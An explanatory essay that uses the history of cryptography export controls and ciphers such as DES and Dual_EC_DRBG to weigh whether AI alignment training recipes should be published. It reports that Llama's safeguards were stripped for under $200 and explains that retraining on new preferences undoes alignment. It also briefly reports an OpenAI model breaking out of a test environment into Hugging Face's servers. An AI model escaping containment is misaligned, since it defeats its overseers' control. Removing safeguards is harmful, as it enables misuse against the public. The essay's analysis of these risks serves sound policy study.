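# Lessons from the Cryptography Debates for Releasing Alignment Training Recipes

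## The analogy between publishing ciphers and publishing alignment methods

From the 1970s, the United States government tried to limit the publication and export of strong cryptography, the techniques that keep a message unreadable to everyone except its intended recipient, but by 2000 it had largely given up. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question about whether to publish alignment training recipes. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. An alignment training recipe is the data, code, written principles, reward signals and settings another group would need to repeat that training. Outside researchers who have a recipe can check the method and improve it. But the methods that give a model its safeguards can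 also remove them, so a published recipe may also help people who want to misuse a model. Advocates of openness often respond to this concern by citing the history of cryptography.

### Ciphers, keys and the dispute over them

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again, using a secret number called the key that only the correspondents know. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key can still try every possible key. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Diffie and Landau (2002) write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a personal computer of 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in a month or so, and that a good cipher with a 56-bit key is $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times harder to crack. This is why cryptographers can safely publish their ciphers, and why they follow Kerckhoffs's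 principle that a cipher must stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

Until the 1970s, both correspondents needed the same key, so they had to meet or trust a courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Each person has two mathematically linked keys and publishes one. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key unlocks it. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computation than any attacker can carry out. This let strangers write to each other securely, and internet commerce came to depend on it.

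Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors, and his account with Susan Landau supplies most of the dates in this outline of the dispute:

- 1976: Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography.
- 1977: The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from IBM with a 56-bit key, for its own sensitive but unclassified information.
- 1981: The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, had hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal restraints on cryptographic research. The committee proposed only that authors send the agency their papers voluntarily.
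- 1992: The NSA, the Commerce Department and a leading software maker agreed on easier export for products with keys of up to 40 bits.
- 1993: The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys.
- 1996: A National Research Council panel, heavy with former officials, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. A federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code.
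- 1998: The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed to leave mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which implied controls on anything stronger.
- 1999 and 2000: With a bill to loosen the rules heading for the floor of the House, the White House announced that it would loosen them itself. New regulations followed in January 2000 and a further relaxation in July.

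The attempt to control cryptography research collapsed early, but the attempt to control products lasted longer. Diffie and Landau estimate that export controls kept cryptography from spreading widely, both in the United States and abroad, for forty of their fifty years. The controls had this effect at home because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build a strong version for home and a weak one for export. The common claim that controls on cryptography "failed" is therefore true of the 1990s but less true of the decades before.

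### How post-training gives a model its behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous amount of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it has no settled way of answering a question or declining to. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape how the model answers, refuses and acts. Developers usually use the same ingredients, but they vary the order and details.

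Alignment training recipes begin with people, or an existing model, writing good replies to a range of sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies more probable.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and judging them is quicker, so the next ingredient is the preference comparison. The model produces two answers to the same request and a judge picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score $r$ such that differences in score predict the judge's choices:

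$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means that the judge would pick A about 88% of the time. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the main model directly from the comparisons.)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because heavy optimisation against an imperfect score tends to produce strange, bad answers that still score well. For mathematics and programming, the score can instead come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

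In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then uses the same list to compare answers. This replaces thousands of human judgments with a few pages of text.

### What a developer can release

A complete recipe includes the sample requests and example answers, the comparisons, the principles, the reward model or automatic checks, and the training code. It also includes dull but important details, including how fast the weights change, how large the drift penalty is, how much of each kind of data to use and in what order, and when to stop.

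A developer can publish a paper, code, data or weights without publishing the rest. A skilled reader can rebuild the method from a paper but still has to make the data and find the settings. Code saves the engineering work but produces nothing without data. The data contain most of what is specific to one model's intended behaviour, because the developer uses the examples and comparisons to define a good answer. Another group that has the data, code, settings and enough computing power can give similar behaviour to a different model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with ordinary software and train it further, even if the developer has not explained how it was made.

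People call several kinds of model release "open". Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training recipe may be secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) object to calling the first kind "open source". Their main example is Meta's Llama family of models, for which Meta published the weights but withheld the training data. Outsiders could specialise Llama for new tasks but could not rebuild it, and when they noticed an odd habit in a model, such as overusing the word "delve", they could only guess which data had caused it. Nobel and colleagues compare this to trying to recover a recipe from a cake.

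But Nobel and colleagues also report that other people produced versions of Llama, including one known as "badLlama", with all the original safeguards removed, and they put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. The people who did this had Meta's weights but not its training data. In that case, at least, secrecy about the data hindered people who wanted to understand the model more than people who wanted to misuse it.

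### Four claims from cryptography

Spelled out in full, the argument that runs from the history of ciphers to the publication of alignment recipes needs four claims:

1. Open scrutiny makes protection stronger. More people look for flaws, and developers repair the flaws they report.
2. Publication gives attackers little they lack. Capable attackers already know the methods or can work them out.
3. Controls on publication cannot be enforced at a tolerable cost. Copies are free and borders leak, and the burden falls mostly on people who obey the law.
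4. Alignment recipes resemble ciphers in these respects.

For a long time, the first claim rested mostly on the experience of security engineers, with very little formal argument. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) provides a proof. In its model, hackers choose which computer system to inspect for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report what they find so that someone can fix it. Malicious hackers exploit or sell it, and on average they gain more from a discovery. Closed systems take more effort to inspect than open ones, which mostly discourages the well-meaning hackers because they tend to have less to gain. Malicious hackers therefore make up a larger share of those inspecting a closed system. Given enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every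 situation in which no hacker would do better by choosing differently.

Park and Park remark that AI companies have lately used obscurity arguments to justify keeping models secret, but the theorem does not settle whether the companies are wrong. It requires that at least some of the well-meaning hackers can inspect the open system at no cost, and Park and Park say the result does not automatically carry over if inspection costs everyone a little. Anyone can read a published recipe for free, but testing it by repeating the training takes computing power. The model also treats a flaw as dealt with once a well-meaning person finds it first, which is reasonable for a website whose owner can install a repair. A developer who learns of a flaw in a recipe can correct the next model, but not the copies of the last one that people have downloaded.

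The fourth claim is essential because the other three could all be true of ciphers and have no bearing on AI. The two cases already differ in who wants to publish. In the 1970s, academics wanted to publish and a government agency wanted to stop them. The leading AI companies mostly keep their recipes to themselves, for commercial as well as safety reasons, without a government having to make them. The third claim is an argument against censors and border controls, so it has little force against a company that decides not to publish.

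### The case for holding back

The rival argument starts from the premise that some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weights models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives biology as the worrying case. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas defending a population against it would take years even if all went well. Ciphers are close to the opposite case, because a published cipher is itself a means of defence, and the harm governments feared was losing their own ability to listen in. An alignment method is somewhere between the two, since it protects when a developer applies it and can do damage when someone applies it in reverse.

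The second premise is that nobody can undo a release. Anthropic makes this point about weights, as do *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It applies equally to datasets and papers. Withholding something, by contrast, leaves a developer free to publish it later.

The conclusion follows if early restraint also sacrifices little. Suppose that a year's delay forgoes a benefit $B$, that a dangerous release would do harm $H$, and that $p$ is the probability both that the release is dangerous and that a year of study would reveal it. Delay is then worthwhile when $pH > B$. If $H is large enough, this holds even when $p$ is small, which is why the argument is persuasive.

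The history of cryptography offers evidence for both a small and a large $B$. Diffie and Landau observe that in 1950 a ban on exporting a product with few foreign customers cost American companies very little. By the 1990s most potential customers were abroad, and the same kind of ban could decide whether a product succeeded. AI looks closer to the 1990s case, at least for weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public ones by 2025. A particular unpublished recipe may still be closer to the 1950 case. The inequality also leaves out the possibility that somebody else publishes the same recipe during the year of waiting, which would mean the delay achieves much less. This is the second claim from cryptography, and much of the disagreement is about how likely it is.

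The cautious side can make these arguments without supporting a ban. Amodei calls open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good, denies that Anthropic has ever sought to prohibit open-weight models, and asks for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. On this view, the tests would show whether openness adds to the danger.

### Who draws the parallel, and to what end

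People who compared AI with cryptography in 2026 mostly discussed model weights and addressed training recipes only by implication. The most direct comparison is in Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, published that summer. Coin Center is an advocacy group for cryptocurrency, a technology built on freely available cryptography, and it wants American developers to release open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones. Its argument combines the second and third claims. Criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, because strong encryption without a government key already existed and was spreading. Coin Center argues that AI safety rules will likewise restrict defenders but not attackers.

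As evidence, it cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The incident shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it does not show that attackers gain little from open weights, which is the part of the argument that Anthropic disputes.

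Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use the same history for a different purpose, advising countries that have no leading AI developer of their own and depend on American or Chinese models. They draw the usual lesson from the 1990s, that export controls struggle against software anyone can copy almost for free, and they think open-weight models raise the problem again. They add that experts take their knowledge of how to build such systems with them when they move to wherever the pay and the computers are best. This point is more relevant to recipes than anything in Coin Center's essay, since much of a recipe is that kind of know-how.

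Other participants prefer other precedents. In an open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), technology companies cite open-source software, which they credit with giving generations of American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge. Gomes agrees that digital copying defeats restrictions imposed by any one country, and uses nuclear inspection as a model for international oversight of the chips that run AI.

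The dispute over publishing cryptography and the newer one over publishing AI research overlapped in December 2026. The NSA was considering rules requiring people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and giving the agency a first look at any important findings, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Reuters described the clearance requirement as potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the failed controls of the 1990s. Its sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request.

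## What stays secret in a cipher and in a trained model

Users of a cipher need to keep only the key secret. The history of cryptography is a good guide to publishing alignment recipes if a trained model also contains something that works like a key, and a much weaker guide if it doesn't.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the standard definition, which is that the security of a system must depend only on the choice of its keys. Designers should therefore assume that the enemy knows the algorithm, but the principle does not require them to publish it. An army may keep its cipher secret, as long as it would lose nothing important if the enemy obtained a copy.

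The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they liked. The French army was then using a codebook that in practice only commanders-in-chief could use, because any officer who carried a copy into battle might lose it. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. He added that officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give away the keys of good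 ciphers.

The principle works because a key is small, replaceable and separate from the design. Few people need to know the key, and if it leaks, they can choose another. An army that loses a codebook, by contrast, has to compile and deliver a new one. Critics can study the whole design without endangering any messages, because the design contains no information about which key anyone chose.

Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage, which an army should not count on during a long campaign. He also disagreed with experts who thought a cipher was good enough if it resisted attack for three or four hours. He pointed out that once the enemy has worked out a key, they can instantly read every later message that uses it.

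### The arithmetic of key length

An attacker who can try $R$ keys a second needs at most

$$T = \frac{2^k}{R}$$

seconds to find a key of $k$ bits, and about half that on average. At a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about $10^{22}$ years |

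Lengthening a key from 56 bits to 128 requires nine more bytes of storage and a little more computation from the user, but it multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{72}$, or nearly $5 \times 10^{21}$. A computer a million times faster would still need about $10^{16}$ years. Cryptographers call the computation an attacker needs the work factor. Here it grows exponentially with key length, while the user's storage and computation hardly change.

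The formula gives only an upper limit, because a badly designed cipher may have a shortcut that finds the key without trying most of the possibilities. Confidence that a cipher has no such shortcut comes mainly from years of failed attempts to find one, which is the practical reason for letting strangers see the design.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government cipher of 1977, tested the principle by accident, because its designers published the full algorithm but kept their reasons secret. Much of its strength comes from the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. Outsiders didn't know why IBM had chosen the entries in these tables, and since the NSA had advised IBM, many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use.

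The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected this suspicion. According to its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA did not tamper with the algorithm, though it did convince IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Sixteen years later, Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, disclosed the design rules and the reason for the silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of finding a key by following how the difference between two messages changes as they pass through the cipher, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

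Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. Against DES, their version requires the attacker to choose about $2^{47}$ messages and get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt them all. Coppersmith reasonably calls this infeasible. He has an interest in defending his own design, but outsiders could check this claim once they had the attack.

The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about openness. Secrecy kept a powerful attack out of the public literature for about sixteen years, so hiding knowledge can work. But it also added to suspicion of a sound design for almost as long, and presumably left other designers without a defence they needed. Researchers used differential methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, in 1988 and 1990.

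DES failed because of its key length, which had never been secret. At a government workshop in 1976, officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10–12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

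The government was still promoting DES two decades later. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. It had searched about a quarter of the possible keys, and searching all of them would have taken nine and a half days. EFF (1999) reported that the following January a worldwide team testing 240 billion keys a second found another key in under 23 hours. Even at that rate, finding a 128-bit key could take more than $10^{19}$ years.

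Because the algorithm and key length were public, outsiders could estimate the cost of an attack twenty years before anyone demonstrated one. Users could also strengthen the protection without inventing a new cipher. Some encrypted each message three times with two different keys, which increased the work of trying every key to $2^{112}$ encryptions, although an attacker with many messages in both readable and encrypted form could break the scheme with less work.

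### A published standard with a hidden key

Publication did much less good in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a standard in June 2006. Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace its history. (Bernstein is the mathematician who had sued for the right to publish encryption code.)

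The generator uses two published constants, $P$ and $Q$, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number $s$, its state. It outputs most of the digits of $x(sQ)$, the horizontal coordinate of the point $sQ$, and then replaces its state with $x(sP)$. An ordinary observer who sees the output cannot recover $s$. But suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. That person can reconstruct the point $sQ$ from the output and multiply it by $d$:

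$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The x-coordinate of $sP$ is the generator's next state, which lets the observer predict later outputs. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but guessing them takes at most 65,536 attempts. Nobody has published $d$, so Bernstein and colleagues, working with others, put their own constants into real software to measure the danger. A small computing cluster broke the easiest product to attack in less than three seconds.

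In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked where $Q$ had come from. A colleague working on the standard replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it and had forbidden him to discuss the idea in public. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced the possible back door at a conference in August 2007, fourteen months after the standard appeared. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. Its rules let users generate their own constants but denied government certification to products that used them.

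Although most academic cryptographers considered the generator dead by the end of 2007, dozens of commercial software libraries offered it, and it was the default in one from RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, when newspapers described leaked NSA documents. NIST (2014) then dropped it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Outside experts whom NIST had asked to review the affair concluded that NIST had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*.

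Outsiders quickly found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, but nobody was obliged to act on their warning. NIST advised against using the generator only six years later, and removed it from the standard later still, when it issued its final revised guidance, as Threatpost reported. The generator also met only half of Kerckhoffs's requirement, because its algorithm was public but its security depended on a second secret, $d$, that did not belong to the user.

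An open-weight model released without its training recipe has a similar gap. Anyone can read its weights, but nobody outside the developer knows how training produced them. With the full recipe, another group could repeat the training and check, at least roughly, whether the stated method produces a model that behaves the same way. This is a reason to publish the recipe even if publishing it doesn't improve anyone's safeguards.

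### Looking for the key in a trained model

A developer keeps a closed model on its own servers, so outsiders can only send it requests. The weights and the access controls are therefore the natural candidates for the key.

The weights make a poor key. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, while a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If the weights leak, the developer can train another model, but the stolen one will still work. The weights are also part of the system being secured, because they determine what the model does. They are more like the French army's codebook, which was bulky, slow to replace and dangerous to lose.

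Access control is closer to a key, because a developer can quickly cancel a password, close an account or tighten a filter. But these measures mainly keep strangers out, and much misuse comes from people with accounts. A cipher usually protects two correspondents who trust each other from a third party, whereas a chatbot's attacker may be the user it is supposed to answer.

Nothing in an open-weight model stays secret. A safeguard trained into the model is a tendency stored in the same numbers as its abilities, so the developer has no separate key to withhold. Outside filters run as separate software, which the new owner can leave out. The closest relative in computer security may be digital rights management, software that tries to stop people who have bought a film from copying it. The buyer's device must be able to unlock the film to play it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall,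 Mundahl and Park, 2025) notes in a footnote that digital rights management is one of the few areas where designers still commonly rely on obscurity.

No known safeguard for an open-weight model has an exponential work factor, where each small addition doubles the attacker's work. Developers can make removal more laborious, and researchers have measured by how much. Removing Llama's safeguards cost less than $200, by the estimate already quoted. If safeguards behaved like cipher keys, adding 20 bits would raise that to about $210 million, and adding another 20 would put removal beyond the reach of any government.

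The attacker also has to do the work only once. If correspondents use different keys, breaking one leaves the others intact, but once someone removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anyone can download it for free. This is worse than the problem Kerckhoffs warned about with later messages sent under a broken key. Correspondents can switch to a new key, but the developer cannot change the copies already in circulation. Even a safeguard that cost $1 million to remove would offer little protection if one group paid to remove it and shared the result.

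### Why a recipe has no built-in direction

The formula for learning from preference comparisons contains two scores and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other, with no term for harm or honesty. If the judge consistently picks shorter answers, the reward model will learn to give short answers high scores, and the main model will learn to write them. The models learn a judge's preferences about dangerous requests in the same way. Constitutional AI doesn't fix the values being trained either, since a different list of principles will produce a model with different habits.

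A recipe's data and principles therefore determine what behaviour it trains, and another group can replace them with its own. The code, the settings and the rules about when to stop would remain useful to that group whatever behaviour it wanted. A developer that publishes only its principles and examples reveals a lot about its intentions but rather little about how to make training work. Publishing only the code and settings reveals little about what the developer intends, but it is probably more useful to somebody with bad intentions and their own data, because it shows how to make training work.

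Ciphers are neutral too, because criminals can encrypt their messages as well as anyone. But a criminal who uses a published cipher does not weaken the encryption on other people's messages, whereas someone who trains an open-weight model on different preferences can undo the protection its developer put there. The method's neutrality matters more for AI because the attacker has a copy of the model that needs protecting.

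Keeping the recipe secret would not protect an open-weight model, as the removal of Llama's safeguards showed. Secrecy may do more to hinder a group that wants to turn a model with no post-training into a capable assistant, since that group needs a complete, working method.

### Hiding the recipe of a closed model

There is a better argument for secrecy with closed models. An attacker who knows which situations the training examples covered can guess which ones they missed. With the full recipe and enough computing power, the attacker could train a similar model and practise on it without the developer noticing the failed attempts. Hall and colleagues also warn that publishing the metrics developers use to score models in training and testing can make them easier to game. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They know of no good parallel in security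 research, where publishing a system's details does not in itself make it worse at its job.

The traditional reply is that hidden safeguards go untested. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that hiding a flaw makes it less likely that anyone will repair it and more likely that someone will exploit it. Outsiders can test a closed model without its recipe by sending it requests and reporting bad answers. But they cannot easily tell whether a bad answer comes from a gap in the examples, a faulty score or a poor choice of settings, so the developer has to find the cause alone.

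This reply is most persuasive for closed models, because their developers can act on what they learn. When a developer repairs a model on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once. Publishing a recipe therefore brings the clearest security benefit when the developer has the strongest commercial reasons to keep it secret, and when an attacker may also learn the most from it.

How much the attacker would learn is an empirical question, and Hall and colleagues offer no measurements. In the meantime, a developer can apply Kerckhoffs's test and ask whether its safeguards would still hold if the recipe leaked. If they would, secrecy is a modest extra precaution. Otherwise, the developer is relying on a secret that many employees know and some will take to their next job.

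### The 2025 argument against obscurity in AI

Hall and colleagues make the fullest case that AI developers should learn from computer security, though their position is more moderate than their title suggests. They accept that concealing a system's design can make it harder to attack when engineers have also taken every known precaution, because an attacker has more to find out. They object to relying on concealment as the main defence, which creates a false sense of security. They also argue that closed habits weaken systems over time, because other engineers cannot learn from mistakes they never hear about. They state that their approach does not require anyone to disclose every detail.

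They recommend that developers invite outside testing and agree in advance how people should report flaws. The usual practice in security is to tell the developer privately first, then tell the public once there has been time for a fix. They also argue that the public needs assurance about technologies it can neither understand nor avoid, and that market pressure will not provide it because most customers do not know what to ask for.

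Hall and colleagues' main historical example is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Around 2000, many organisations believed that this made personal records safe to publish. Researchers then identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data, including data from AOL and Netflix. Theoretical doubts had existed for years, but only working attacks changed what organisations did. The example is good evidence for letting researchers publish attacks. It is also evidence for caution about releases because, as they acknowledge, nobody could take back the data already public.

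The paper is weakest on misuse, which it covers in a few paragraphs. It compares AI with encrypted messaging and with Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but security researchers have overwhelmingly supported them because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists. The same argument holds for some uses of a model without safeguards, such as Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in. It is much less convincing for detailed help with a biological weapon, which is dangerous and has few legitimate users. Hall and colleagues say that the parallel is limited, that the right answer depends on context, and that security has no counterpart to the fear that AI threatens human existence. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security, because its flaws, like AI's, are hard to fix.

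Their case is therefore good support for open testing but weaker support for releasing every recipe. Its most useful proposal for recipes may be the threat model, a statement of which attackers a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it is not meant to stop. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have paid less attention to that last part. A developer could state, for example, that its model's refusals should hold against someone who can only type requests, but are not guaranteed to hold against someone who has the weights.

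## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

After a developer decides which attackers its safeguards should stop, it still has to judge whether publishing a method would help those attackers more than it helps defenders. The security value of disclosure is the harm that publication prevents minus the harm it enables.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a framework for estimating this value. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a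 version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also appealed to computer security, objecting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that either side could assume that publishing AI research works like disclosing software flaws.

### The factors on each side

Publication gives nothing new to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or by hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also does little for attackers who can't use what they read, perhaps because they lack the money, equipment or know-how to apply it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes, skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it.

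Which attackers benefit from publication depends on what the researcher releases. An original insight helps expert attackers who had nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled attackers, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

A warning doesn't help defenders who already know about the danger, so warnings are most valuable for systems with many hidden weaknesses and least valuable where there is one obvious way to misuse the technology. Defenders also need enough people working on a fix, a fix that works, and an easy way to get it to everyone at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for all visitors at once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

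Shevlane and Dafoe count only deliberate misuse. They leave out scientific progress, economic growth and the ability of outsiders to hold laboratories to account, so a publication with a negative security value may still be worthwhile.

They also tell researchers to ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a conference writing its rules, because if every group assumes that the others will publish, they all will. It is less convincing for a single company whose foreign rivals will not follow its example. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) suggests that the main sources of disagreement include beliefs about whether restraint works, how large the risks are, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.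 Two people who agree about how dangerous a method is can therefore still disagree about publishing it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to repair than code. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection software helps only partly. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news for research, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. Defenders are also often large technology companies, which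 gain less from publication because they are the most likely to make the discovery themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a weakness could cause 100 units of harm. (The example is purely illustrative, and neither the formulas nor the numbers come from Shevlane and Dafoe.) Let $a$ be the chance that attackers would have the knowledge anyway and $s$ their ability to use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Publication then adds this much harm:

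$$(1-a) \times s \times 100$$

Let $d$ be the chance that defenders would have the knowledge anyway and $f$ the share of the harm that a fix can remove, allowing for people who never install it. Publication then removes this much harm:

$$(1-d) \times f \times 100$$

Take $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$, so that attackers gain 10 units. For a software flaw with a good patch, $f$ might be 0.8. Defenders then remove 56 units, and publication helps. For a method of removing safeguards from a model whose weights are already public, $f$ might be 0.05. Defenders remove only 3.5 units, and publication does harm. The two sides balance when

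$$f = \frac{(1-a)s}{1-d} = \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.14$$

With these numbers, publication would be justified even if only one user in seven installed a perfect patch. But the threshold is sensitive to the other values. If somebody turns the paper into an easy-to-use tool and $s$ rises to 0.8, attackers gain 40 units and the break-even value of $f$ rises to 0.57. The case for publication is also weaker when defenders are already well informed. If $d$ is 0.9, publishing even the easily patched flaw removes only 8 units, less than attackers gain.

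The formulas also don't account for the order of events. Suppose the finder warns the software maker privately, and the patch removes 56 units of harm before anyone publishes. Only 44 units remain, so publication now gives attackers 4.4 units instead of 10. The private warning has already produced most of the benefit, so the public announcement must be justified by other benefits, such as persuading more users to install the patch.

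Cipher attacks, software flaws, alignment recipes and safety-removal methods differ most in whether a fix exists and how far it spreads:

| Publication | Would attackers have it anyway? | Can they use it? | Is there a fix? | Does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cipher | Sometimes | Only if products use the cipher | Yes, replace the cipher | Easily before adoption, slowly after |
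| Software flaw | Often | Yes, especially with ready-made attack code | Usually | Quickly where updates are automatic |
| Alignment recipe | In part | Only with a model and computing power | Improvements to future models | Through developers, but not to downloaded copies |
| Safety-removal method | Often | Yes, if they have the weights | Hardly any | Not to downloaded copies |

### HAWK, a cipher attack before adoption

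A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. It was a candidate in a NIST competition to choose new standards, and NIST wanted people to attack the candidates. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025), Liu encouraged cryptographers on NIST's behalf to keep attacking them.

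HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced a much better attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked on the problem for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with one researcher who didn't specialize in that branch of cryptography. The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure underlying HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not settled whether anyone could find one.

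For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's published code is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the intended security, but it would also have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

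Anthropic sent the attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers in June and published it on July 28. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists the scheme as withdrawn.

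This case is about as favourable to publication as one can be. No product used HAWK, so attackers had nothing to attack, and withdrawing it removed the danger completely. The timing was essential because, if browsers and banks had already adopted HAWK, publication would have given attackers a target until everyone replaced it. Anthropic says that researchers need to decide what to do if a model breaks a cipher in everyday use. In December 2026, the NSA was considering asking to see that kind of finding first.

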